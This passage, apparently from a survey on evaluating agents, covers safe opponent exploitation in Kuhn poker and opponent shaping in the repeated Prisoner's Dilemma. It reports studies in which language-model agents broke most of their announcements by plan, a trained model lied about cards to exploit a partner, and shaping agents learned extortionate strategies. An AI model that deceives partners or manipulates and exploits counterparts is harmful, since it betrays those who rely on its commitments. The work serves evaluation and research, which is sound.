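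The same problem is clearer in the Diner's Dilemma, a relative of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally. Each diner gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all are better off if everyone orders a cheap one. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five language-model agents played the game for ten rounds. The agents wrote a private plan, announced an order and then placed one. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements, and Llama-4-Maverick agents broke 98.4%. But the GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00 each, while the Llama agents announced expensive meals, ordered cheap ones and earned 2.99.

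In this game, over 96% of the broken announcements by both models matched a private plan to announce one thing and do another. That fits the everyday idea of a premeditated lie, but the experiment may have encouraged it by asking agents to write down their intended order and their intended announcement separately. The written plan also may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, before it had seen any results, but only 6% in the second, so a single-round test would have given a very different picture of its behavior.

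The harm is more direct in groups of different models, where some treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An agent's broken announcements may do little damage among copies of itself but harm a partner that relies on them.

An earlier experiment found much less evidence of planning. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in single-round games, and the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models usually did so without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had written the announcements to give every model the same opportunities. They argue that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own as well. This is plausible,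 but a model that departs from an announcement it didn't choose hasn't necessarily lied.

An agent can also break a promise because its play is unstable. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran four small models in ten-round games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. When the models could not exchange messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move after every round in 91.5% of its runs across the games. An agent that promised to cooperate every round but alternated between cooperating and defecting would break half its promises without planning to deceive anyone.

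When agents could exchange messages, the share of rounds in which an agent changed its move fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, averaged over all models and games, and by 45.8 percentage points in the dilemma. Across the games, the agents also chose the mutually beneficial move more often. Asking for promises therefore changes the play an evaluator is trying to measure, so results from a dilemma with messages may not apply to the same agents playing without them.

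## How much an agent can risk to exploit or to cooperate

Equilibrium play in Kuhn poker is safe, but it only breaks even against some weak players, such as the Nit. Always defecting in the dilemma is safe too, but it rules out mutual cooperation. To earn more in either game, an agent has to accept some risk of being exploited. Researchers have worked out how much it can risk while still keeping a guarantee.

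### Gifts in Kuhn poker

Ganzfried and Sandholm showed in *Safe opponent exploitation* (2012, with a fuller version in 2015) that a poker agent can sometimes exploit an opponent and still be sure of averaging at least the game value. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023). An older method by McCracken and Bowling guaranteed safety only if the match went on forever.

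The idea depends on gifts, which an opponent makes by playing a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent's. In Kuhn poker, a gift is a plainly bad move, such as folding a King or calling with a Jack. An agent playing that equilibrium strategy then averages more than the game value. It can risk the difference later, because losing all of it would only bring the agent back to the game value.

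The main algorithm, Risk What You've Won in Expectation, keeps a running budget:

1. The budget starts at zero.
2. The agent builds a model of the opponent from the hands so far.
3. It considers every strategy whose exploitability is no larger than the budget, and picks the one that earns the most against the model. With a budget of zero, only equilibrium strategies qualify.
4. It plays the hand, and both players show their cards.
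5. The agent calculates what it would average if the opponent always played this card as it just did and otherwise made the best response. It subtracts the game value and adds the result to the budget.

If the opponent's moves are consistent with a best response, step 5 subtracts the full exploitability of the agent's strategy from the budget. If the opponent made a mistake, step 5 adds back the amount the opponent lost by it.

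Suppose the agent is always the second player, and its opponent passes at the start of every hand and then calls any bet, whatever its card. The agent's best response is to play the equilibrium strategy without the bluffs. Assume it works this out after the first hand:

| Hand | Budget before | Agent bluffs with a Jack | Opponent's card | Agent's card | Play | Agent's result | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
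| 1 | 0 | 1/3 of the time | Jack | King | pass, bet, call | +2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | Never | Queen | Jack | pass, pass | −1 | 1/18 |
| 3 | 1/18 | 1/6 of the time | Jack | Queen | pass, pass | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 of the time | Queen | King | pass, bet, call | +2 | 0 |

In hand 1, the opponent calls with a Jack. An opponent who always does this loses an extra unit whenever the agent has the King, which is half the time the opponent holds a Jack. The opponent holds a Jack in a third of hands, so this mistake loses them an average of 1/6 of a unit per hand.

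The agent's budget is now large enough for it to stop bluffing, which has an exploitability of 1/9. The opponent makes no mistake in hand 2, so the budget falls by the full 1/9, leaving 1/18. That is enough for the agent to cut its bluffing rate to 1/6, but not to zero. Only the average value of the opponent's mistakes adds to the budget, not gains from lucky cards. The agent wins 2 units in hand 4, as it did in hand 1, but the budget stays at zero because calling with a Queen loses nothing on average against an equilibrium player.

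The guarantee follows from adding up the changes in the budget. On average, the budget is at most the agent's lead over the game value, because step 5 assumes the opponent plays perfectly wherever the agent hasn't seen otherwise. The agent never risks more than its budget, so the budget can't fall below zero. Its expected winnings over any number of hands are therefore at least the game value times that number.

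This caution reduces the agent's winnings. The opponent loses an average of 1/6 of a unit per hand by calling with a Jack, but the agent gets credit only when it sees the call. A simpler version of the algorithm plays either an equilibrium or, when the budget covers it, a full best response. Over a long match against this opponent, it could stop bluffing in three of every seven hands. By direct calculation, it would average 0.27 units per hand, compared with 0.22 for equilibrium play and 0.33 for a best response.

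How much a safe agent can gain depends on the kind of opponent. Murgoci and colleagues calculated what equilibrium play and a best response earn against their test players, averaged over both seats. Wherever equilibrium play earns more than zero, the opponent is making gifts:

| Opponent | Equilibrium play | Best response | Makes gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder: always passes and folds | 0.14 | 1.00 | Yes |
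| Always-bettor: bets and calls with every card | 0.11 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Calling station: rarely folds, bets only a King | 0.10 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Nit: bets and calls only with a King | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| Maniac: bets every Jack and King, calls with every Queen | 0 | 0.25 | No |

A safe agent can never profit from the Nit or the Maniac, because neither makes a plainly bad move and the agent's budget therefore stays at zero. This is true of any safe algorithm. If the agent ever left equilibrium against a player who looked like the Nit, a stronger opponent could imitate the Nit up to that moment and then make the best response. The agent would end up with less than the game value, which breaks the guarantee.

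### Approximate equilibria and hidden cards

Kuhn poker is unusual because its equilibrium is known. For full-sized poker, programs solve a simplified version and translate the solution back to the full game, which yields only an approximate equilibrium. Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need at least one exact equilibrium, so they don't apply to the full game.

Jeary and Turrini replace the game value with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent starts with. The agent plays that strategy until it has collected enough gifts, then switches to a best response. They prove that the agent will never average less than the starting strategy's worst case. In simplified forms of poker, they report gains over playing the starting strategy throughout. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly requires that adapting to an opponent not make the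 agent more exploitable.

The strength of these guarantees depends on the starting strategy. If an agent playing second in Kuhn poker starts out never bluffing, its worst case is below the game value. The best response to this strategy folds every Queen, so an opponent who sometimes calls with a Queen, as an equilibrium player would, appears to be making gifts. The agent could risk these apparent gifts and fall below the game value without breaking its guarantee.

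Hidden cards make it harder to model the opponent. In real poker, a player who folds doesn't show the card. An agent that looked only at the Queens it had seen after its own bets would find that the opponent had called with all of them, because the Queens the opponent folded stayed hidden. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, proves that more hands don't correct this kind of error, because the estimate settles on the wrong number and the agent becomes more confident in it.

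In Kuhn poker, the agent can estimate how often its opponent folded a Queen. It knows how many Queens the opponent should have held, and every call reveals the card, so it can subtract the calls made with a Queen from the expected number of Queens. In larger games, another round of betting may follow a call and end in a fold, so the card can stay hidden. Two opponents may then produce the same public actions while one folds mostly weak hands and the other mostly strong ones, and the agent should respond to them differently. To tell them apart, it has to stay in the hand until the cards are shown, and doing that too often may lose it a lot of chips.

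Guo measures how often an agent can make its opponent face a particular decision without lowering the agent's guarantee by more than a set amount. In Kuhn poker, an agent can sometimes do this without lowering its guarantee at all. A first player using the a = 0 equilibrium never bets at the start, so it never learns how often its opponent calls with a Queen. With a = 1/3, the worst case is the same, but the opponent faces a bet with a Queen in two hands out of nine.

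In other games the safe rate can be zero, and then the agent can't learn about that decision without accepting a lower guarantee, no matter how many hands it plays. Where the rate is above zero, the number of hands required is roughly inversely proportional to it, and halving the error takes about four times as many hands. Guo's method first looks for oddities in the public actions and then steers some hands to a showdown. Given a million hands against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round, it raised the profit the agent could be sure of by 43% compared with watching public actions alone. The estimates assume that the opponent doesn't change its play while the agent collects data, but the limit on losses holds even if it does.

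### Exploitation without a guarantee

AlphaExploitem, Murgoci and colleagues' agent, learns to exploit opponents from past hands without keeping a budget. It extends an earlier poker program, AlphaHoldem, which plays each hand without using information from previous ones. One part of the network processes the agent's cards and another processes the betting in the current hand. AlphaExploitem adds a transformer, the type of network used in language models, which summarises each finished hand against the same opponent and then combines the summaries into a description of how that opponent plays.

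Murgoci and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning against three groups of opponents. The first was a league of its own strongest earlier versions, the second a wider collection of its past versions, and the third a set of simple players with fixed weaknesses. In Kuhn poker there were seven of these simple players, including the five in the table above. The researchers held back seven more for testing. The average winnings per hand were:

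| | Seven opponents seen in training | Seven unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| AlphaExploitem without access to past hands | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium play | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Best response | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The last row is a simple average of the published figures for each opponent. AlphaExploitem took over 90% of the possible winnings from opponents it had trained against and about half from new ones. Without access to past hands, it did little better than equilibrium play against familiar opponents and slightly worse against new ones, so nearly all of its advantage came from using those hands to adapt to the opponent.

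These winnings also show that AlphaExploitem took risks a safe agent would have refused. If it had won nothing from the Nit and the Maniac, who make no gifts, its average would have been only 0.33 per hand, even with perfect play against the other five training opponents. It averaged 0.38, so it must have won at least 0.16 per hand on average from those two.

Exploiting an opponent is dangerous if the opponent is only pretending to be weak. The first player's best response to the Nit bluffs with every Jack and folds every Queen to a bet, which earns 1/6 of a unit per hand. If the supposed Nit then starts calling with every Queen and bluffing with every Jack, the agent loses 1/2 per hand, so the opponent recovers the losses from three hands of pretending in one hand. The opponent gives up nothing by pretending while the agent is still playing an equilibrium strategy and gathering evidence.

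Nobody has shown how well AlphaExploitem would cope with this. Only one of the 14 simple players in Kuhn poker changes its strategy, and it alternates between the Maniac and the Folder every 50 hands, whatever the agent does. Murgoci and colleagues also compare the agent with an equilibrium player and conclude that it exploits weak opponents without doing worse against strong ones. In Leduc Hold'em, it fell just short of breaking even against the equilibrium player. As the Caller example showed, however, an equilibrium opponent in Kuhn poker doesn't punish mistakes in the open decisions, where a false Nit would attack. The paper offers no theoretical results, so AlphaExploitem has no theoretical guarantee.

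### Risking a little to cooperate

An agent in the dilemma faces a similar choice. Always defecting guarantees at least 1 point a round, while cooperating risks getting 0. In *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) treat that possible loss as an investment. They want an agent that earns well both against an opponent trying to hurt it and with one that rewards cooperation. Unlike opponent shaping, their method does not try to influence how the other player learns.

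No agent can score perfectly on both measures. An agent that must never risk dropping below 1 point a round can't be the first to cooperate, even with 1% probability. If its partner follows the same rule, both will defect forever. An agent that always cooperates avoids this but gives a defector 5 points a round. The conflict is greatest in the first few rounds, before the agent has won anything.

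It becomes much milder as the match goes on. Suppose the opponent defects first and then copies the agent's last move, and the agent is willing to lose 0.01 points on average over the whole match. Cooperating with a defector costs 1 point, so the agent can begin by cooperating with a probability of 1%. It adds anything it earns above 1 point to its budget and always risks as much as it can:

| Round | Budget before | Chance the agent cooperates | Chance the opponent cooperates | Average change in budget |
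|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1% | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 4% | 0 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4% | +0.16 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 16% | 0 | −0.16 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 16% | +0.64 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 64% | 0 | −0.64 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 64% | +2.56 |
| 9 | 2.56 | 100% | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 100% | 100% | +2 |

The budget quadruples every two rounds, and from round 10 both players cooperate every time. If the opponent had defected throughout, the agent would have lost only the original 0.01 points on average. The early rounds lower the total score by the same amount however long the match lasts, so they hardly matter in a long match.

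Roman and colleagues prove a more general limit on this growth. They assume that the amount by which the agent's average payoff in a round exceeds its security level is at most d times its chance of cooperating in the round before. With P and S for the payoffs of mutual defection and of cooperating alone, and C = d/(P − S), the chance of cooperating can grow each round by a factor of at most

(1 + √(1 + 4C)) / 2

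At C = 1 this is the golden ratio, about 1.62. The usual payoffs give d = 4 and a limit of 2.56 per round, but the agent in the table only doubles its chances per round on average. The limit is higher because it leaves out what the agent loses by cooperating while the other player defects.

Their algorithm, ARCTIC, expresses the budget as a belief about the opponent. With no budget, the agent assumes that its opponent will do whatever hurts the agent most. As the budget grows, the agent gives more weight to the chance that the opponent rewards cooperation, and plays the best response to this mixture. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a related approach, in which the agent assumes that its opponent follows a model with some probability and otherwise plays to do the most damage. Some choices of that probability make the agent much less exploitable while reducing its profit only slightly.

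To test ARCTIC, Roman and colleagues trained neural networks by reinforcement learning and had them play 100 rounds of the dilemma. The payoffs were 1, 3/4, 1/4 and 0, so two constant defectors get 25 points each and two constant cooperators get 75. They compared ARCTIC with a ready cooperator, an agent trained to believe that cooperation will be rewarded. The first number in each cell is the score of the agent on the left:

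| | Against a copy of itself | Against a defector | Against the ready cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0, 25.0 | 25.0, 25.0 | 70.3, 9.9 |
| Ready cooperator | 55.2, 55.2 | 9.9, 70.3 | 55.2, 55.2 |
| ARCTIC, no starting budget | 34.1, 34.1 | 24.8, 25.6 | 57.8, 46.7 |
| ARCTIC, starting budget of 1 | 45.4, 45.4 | 24.6, 26.1 | 56.2, 50.5 |

ARCTIC lost almost nothing to the defector, while the ready cooperator lost more than half of what it could have scored by defecting. With a starting budget, ARCTIC lost another 0.2 points against the defector but gained 11 more when playing a copy of itself. This supports the claim that a small risk can bring a large return.

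Cooperation still fell well short of the level that theory predicts for long matches. Even with the starting budget, two ARCTIC agents gained only about 40% of the difference between constant defection and constant cooperation. The learned version also narrowly missed its safety guarantee. With no starting budget, ARCTIC averaged 24.8 points against the defector, while a strictly safe agent would average at least 25. The experiment used three training runs per agent, so small differences between the scores may not mean much.

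### Safe for the agent

In all this work, "safe" means that the agent won't lose more than a set amount. The other player has no such protection. In the run of poker hands above, the agent risked what it had gained from its opponent's mistake to exploit that opponent further. The more mistakes an opponent makes, the more the agent can risk, so a safe agent can exploit beginners most freely. Poker players accept this as part of the game, but it would be a serious fault in an agent that negotiates with inexperienced customers.

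ARCTIC's results show the same problem in a milder form. The ready cooperator averaged 55.2 points with a copy of itself but 46.7 with ARCTIC, which finished 11 points ahead. The cooperator had been trained to expect rewards for cooperating at least half the time, and ARCTIC cooperated with it about that often. ARCTIC treated the cooperator far better than the ordinary learner did but still exploited it, which an evaluator would miss by checking only the guarantee.

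The guarantee doesn't fully protect the agent either. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent could push ARCTIC into accepting less than a fair share, as long as ARCTIC gets more than it would by defecting. Press and Dyson's extortioner with factor 3 does this. A player who always cooperates with the extortioner still averages more than the 1 point of mutual defection, so the victim would keep adding to its budget and have no reason to stop cooperating.

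DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021) try to close this gap in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*. Their algorithm adapts to several types of opponent but switches to a strategy that enforces a fair share when it detects evidence of exploitation. This is meant to remove the other player's incentive to exploit it. The designer must decide what counts as fair, which neither the game value nor the security level determines.

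## Agents that learn while they play the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent such as ARCTIC tries to work out how its opponent plays. If the opponent is learning too, the agent's moves affect how the opponent will play later. Two learners can end up cooperating or defecting, or one can exploit the other. The outcome depends on how they learn, where they start and what the payoffs are.

### Why independent learners defect

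An independent learner adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment. If the other player cooperates with probability y, then with the usual payoffs, cooperating earns an average of 3y points in the current round, while defecting earns 5y + (1 − y), or 1 + 4y. Defecting therefore earns 1 + y points more than cooperating, which is always at least 1 point.

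Defecting gains the learner an average of 1 + y points in the current round, where y is the probability that the other player cooperates. Only the other player's response in later rounds can outweigh this gain. Let g be how much more likely the other player is to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects. If the learner cooperates with probability x, each extra cooperative move by the other player gives the learner 4 − x more points on average. Cooperating therefore raises the learner's long-run score only if g(4 − x) is greater than 1 + y. When both players cooperate half the time, g has to exceed 3/7, or about 43 percentage points. Most randomly chosen strategies have a smaller g, so both players start to defect. Once they defect nearly all the time, neither sees how the other would respond to steady cooperation.

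*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) reports some of the early experiments. The agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the future payoff from each move in each situation. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, which follows a fixed rule. They had more trouble against another Q-learner, because its behaviour kept changing as it learned. Agents with longer memories and longer periods of trying out moves did best.

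In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that learners drifted toward defection when they repeatedly made small changes to improve their own score. They used payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 a round.

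Independent learners can also learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves this for Q-learners that remember one round. The players start by always defecting, with estimates of future payoffs that are too high. As they defect, the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls until cooperating looks better. The players then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection until the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation has fallen too. From then on, they play win-stay lose-shift.

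The proof of this result covers only two copies of an agent that share one table of estimates, so both change their strategy at the same moment. It also requires the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff, to be greater than (T − R)/(R − P). This ratio is exactly 1 for both the usual payoffs and those that Foerster and colleagues used. The discount factor is always below 1, so the proof doesn't apply to either set of payoffs.

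Bertrand and colleagues call the cooperative outcome collusion, because their concern is pricing programs that learn to keep prices high.

### Shaping the other player's learning

Opponent shaping means acting so as to influence what the other player learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced the first such method for reinforcement learners, LOLA, which is short for the title of their paper. Before each update, a LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take one step of independent learning, and works out how its own strategy would affect that step. It changes its strategy by

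δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

V₁ and V₂ are the expected payoffs of the agent and its opponent, δ is the agent's step size, and η is the step size it assumes for the opponent. ∇₁ and ∇₂ give the effect of small changes in the agent's strategy and the opponent's, respectively. An independent learner uses only the part before the plus sign. The term after it multiplies the agent's gain from a change in the opponent's strategy by the agent's influence on that change.

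Suppose both players currently cooperate half the time, whatever happened in the last round. The agent can change its chance of cooperating after the opponent cooperates separately from its chance after the opponent defects, while the opponent can change only its overall rate of cooperation. With the usual payoffs and η = 0.1, a direct calculation gives these changes, in multiples of δ:

| | After the opponent cooperates | After the opponent defects |
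|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| LOLA's extra term | +1.05 | −1.40 |
| LOLA in total | +0.30 | −2.15 |

The independent learner becomes less cooperative in both situations. The LOLA agent moves towards tit-for-tat, because rewarding an opponent's cooperation and punishing its defection teaches it to cooperate more.

In the experiments, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation, while two independent learners averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues report that LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for independent learners. The 20.8% can't be the share of independent pairs that ended up cooperating, since their average would then have been about −1.8.

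A separate set of matches compared the two kinds of learner directly. Each cell gives the average for the player on the left:

| | Against an independent learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An independent learner does better against LOLA than against a copy of itself, so shaping helps both players here, though LOLA gains more (0.71, compared with 0.45 for the independent learner). Foerster and colleagues also tested an agent that assumes its opponent is using LOLA. It averaged −1.17 against LOLA, worse than another LOLA agent would have done. They took this as an encouraging sign that LOLA is hard to exploit, but warned that an opponent using a broader search might still exploit it.

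LOLA has practical limits as well. In these matches, each agent could see the exact numbers that defined the other's strategy. LOLA also assumes that the opponent is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, show how much agents can lose this way in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each loses 100 points if they crash. LOLA agents learn to drive straight on to force the other to swerve, and when two of them played each other, they averaged −85.96. *LOQA* (2024) describes later methods that try to correct the problem. One of them, SOS, mixes LOLA with a more stable way of learning, while another, COLA, drops the inconsistent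 assumption about the other player.

### Learning to extort a learner

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. M-FOS, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, plans over a hundred. It treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a single larger game:

1. Both players start with random strategies and play a match.
2. The opponent updates its strategy by its own learning rule.
3. M-FOS looks at the strategies both players used and picks a new one for itself.
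4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until 100 matches are over.
5. A standard training method then adjusts M-FOS to raise its total score over all 100 matches.

M-FOS doesn't need the opponent's learning rule, because it learns by trial and error which sequences of strategies earn high rewards. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, it does observe the opponent's exact probabilities of cooperating. In a more complex game about collecting coins, it observes only the opponent's behavior.

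Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways, with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful agents. They used the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues, and the average results per round were:

| Opponent | M-FOS trained with | M-FOS | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Independent learner | Genetic algorithm | −0.75 | −1.69 |
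| LOLA | PPO | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| LOLA | Genetic algorithm | −0.73 | −2.09 |

The paper's main results use the better of the two training methods for each opponent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) accordingly reports that M-FOS earned more against every opponent than it would have from mutual cooperation. But when trained with PPO, M-FOS earned slightly less than this against LOLA and did not exploit LOLA.

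The independent learner's −2.14 is lower than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. No fixed strategy can hold a competent learner below −2 for long, because the learner would eventually find that defecting scores higher. M-FOS keeps the learner below −2 by changing its own strategy. It plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between extortion and outright defection.

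A simplified example with the usual payoffs shows why this works. Suppose a learner cooperates in 80% of rounds, and after each match moves its rate by 10 percentage points in whichever direction would have paid better. The shaper alternates between two strategies:

| Matches | Shaper's strategy | Learner cooperates | Shaper's average | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 … | Tit-for-tat | 80% | 2.76 | 2.76 |
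| 2, 4, 6 … | Always defect | 90% | 4.60 | 0.10 |

After a match against tit-for-tat, the learner shifts toward cooperation, which would have raised its score in that match. After a match against constant defection, it shifts toward defection for the same reason. Each shift comes one match too late because the shaper has already switched strategies, so the shaper averages 3.68 points and the learner 1.43. M-FOS learned a more effective pattern that pushed the learner's score below the payoff for mutual defection.

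Lu and colleagues also tested an opponent without this delay. It could see M-FOS's next strategy and calculate a best response before playing. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using something close to the extortionate strategies of Press and Dyson, which make cooperating better for the opponent than defecting. M-FOS found these strategies by itself, and Lu and colleagues believe it was the first learning algorithm to do so.

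The same method can also produce cooperation. To train M-FOS with copies of itself, Lu and colleagues began with independent learners as opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. The resulting pairs mostly played tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. Lu and colleagues trained these agents separately from the ones that exploited independent learners, so the results don't show that a single agent would both cooperate with its copies and exploit simpler learners. But they do show that a training method's good results in self-play are weak evidence of how its agents will treat simpler learners.

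### Equal learners with unequal results

M-FOS had a clear advantage over the players it exploited. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) models two players with no such advantage. Both follow the same learning rule. Each adjusts its probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and its probability of cooperating after the opponent defects, making small changes that would raise its own long-run score if the other player stayed the same.

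With the usual payoffs, the players can end up cooperating, defecting, or in a stable state where one exploits the other. The following example comes from solving Fujimoto and Kaneko's equations for one such state:

| | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Share of rounds cooperating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 53% | 10% | 40% | 3.12 |
| Exploited player | 98% | 51% | 70% | 1.62 |

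Neither player can gain by changing its own two probabilities. The exploiter earns more than it would from mutual cooperation. The exploited player still earns more than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. If it cooperated less, the exploiter would cooperate less too, and the exploited player would lose more than it saved.

Starting strategies decide which result the players reach, and small differences can matter a great deal. In one set of simulations, Fujimoto and Kaneko raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 3.25. The first player always began by cooperating with probability 0.9 after cooperation and 0.1 after defection. The second player also began with 0.9 after cooperation, and only its starting response to defection varied:

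| Second player's starting chance of cooperating after a defection | Final result |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both cooperate |
| 0.25 | The first player exploits the second |
| 0.65 | Both cooperate |
| 0.70 | The second player exploits the first |

At 0.25, both players at first become more cooperative, but the second becomes too forgiving and the first begins to defect. At 0.65, the same thing happens until the second player starts punishing defection, and cooperation returns. At 0.70, the second player punishes defection so heavily that the first cooperates almost regardless of what the second does, and the second then exploits the first. An evaluator who saw only the final scores could easily conclude that the exploiter had a better algorithm or that somebody had designed it to exploit.

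Exploitation is stable only if defecting gains more against a cooperator (T − R) than against a defector (P − S). With the usual payoffs, these gains are 2 and 1. In the LOLA and M-FOS experiments both gains are 1, so two learners of this kind could only end up both cooperating or both defecting. Whether equal learners exploit each other can therefore depend on which of two seemingly interchangeable versions of the dilemma they play.

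The exploitation in the example above might not last between learners with better memories. The exploited player could raise its average from 1.62 to 1.71 by alternating between cooperation and defection, but it would have to remember its own last move, which the model doesn't allow.

### Language models

Language models have read a great deal about cooperation before anyone trains them on a game, so they might resist the drift to defection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models played against copies of themselves for ten rounds, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded each player for its own score. There were three games:

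- **The repeated dilemma**, with the usual payoffs. The instructions called the moves A and B and did not name the game, to make it harder for the models to rely on what they had read.
- **Split No-Comm**, in which two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values.
- **Trust-and-Split**, in which the players divide coins that are worth 10 each to one of them and 1 each to the other. Each player holds a private card showing rock, paper or scissors, and the winning card decides who values the coins more. The players exchange one message each before they make their claims.

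All the models became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they started out fairly cooperative and learned to defect. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other honestly which card they held but still claimed all the coins, so they would have passed a test for false statements alone.

Piche and colleagues then tried opponent shaping. The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters in the model, which makes it impractical for language models, so they used a newer method called Advantage Alignment. It relies on a move's advantage, which is how much better the move turns out than the average. Ordinary training reinforces moves in proportion to the player's own advantage. Advantage Alignment reinforces them in proportion to

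own advantage + weight × opponent's advantage × sum of own earlier advantages

If earlier rounds went better than average for the agent, the added term reinforces moves that help the opponent. If they went worse, the sum is negative and the term reinforces moves that hurt the opponent. The agent therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment without calculating the opponent's next learning step. It played an average of half its training games against earlier versions of itself, so that it met a variety of opponents.

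In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents played tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round against a constant defector. In Split No-Comm, they played a strategy closer to grim trigger and earned about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with cooperative partners and almost always defected against greedy ones. Two of the eight training runs in that game did not reach the highest joint score.

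For comparison, Piche and colleagues trained other agents to maximise the two players' combined score. These agents learned to cooperate and earned the maximum in Trust-and-Split when they played each other. They did not learn to protect themselves, so greedy agents took everything from them.

In their strictest test, Piche and colleagues trained a new opponent against each agent. One such opponent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, played Trust-and-Split against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that did not learn during the experiment. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-5 nano, sometimes by lying about which card had won. The researchers had the resources for only one such run, and GPT-5 nano's result is weak evidence about larger or newer models.

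When Piche and colleagues trained learners against Advantage Alignment agents, the learners found no way to exploit them and came to cooperate. This is stronger evidence that the agents resist exploitation than a good score against a fixed list of opponents, but the experiment used only the six agents that had reached the highest joint score. The learners also used ordinary reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how Advantage Alignment would fare against a shaper such as M-FOS.

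Shaping can also make language models exploit others. Piche and colleagues describe ShapeLLM, a 2025 method that adapts model-free shaping to language models. In repeated games, ShapeLLM agents steered their opponents into exploitable positions.

### Testing with an opponent that learns

Tests against fixed opponents cannot reveal this kind of exploitation, because those opponents do not learn. Suppose an evaluator saves the strategy that the shaper in the two-strategy example used in match 1. The saved copy is tit-for-tat, so it would pass any test that tit-for-tat passes.

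Freezing the whole agent, rather than just one of its strategies, preserves its ability to shape an opponent's learning, but testing it against a fixed opponent won't reveal that ability. M-FOS's network doesn't change during the 100 matches, but the agent still adapts because it sees the strategies from the last match before choosing its next strategy. A language model with fixed weights could in principle do the same if it kept a record of earlier matches.

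The opponent in the test therefore has to learn too, and the test has to continue long enough for the agent to take advantage of what the opponent learns. A shaper that opens with tit-for-tat will look cooperative in the first few matches, so scores for each match are more informative than a single average. The evaluator can compare the learner's score with two baselines:

| | Learner's average with M-FOS payoffs | What a lower score indicates |
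|---|---|---|
| Always defecting | At least −2 | Learning left the opponent worse off than a simple fixed strategy |
| Mutual cooperation | −1 | The opponent did not get the full benefit of cooperating |

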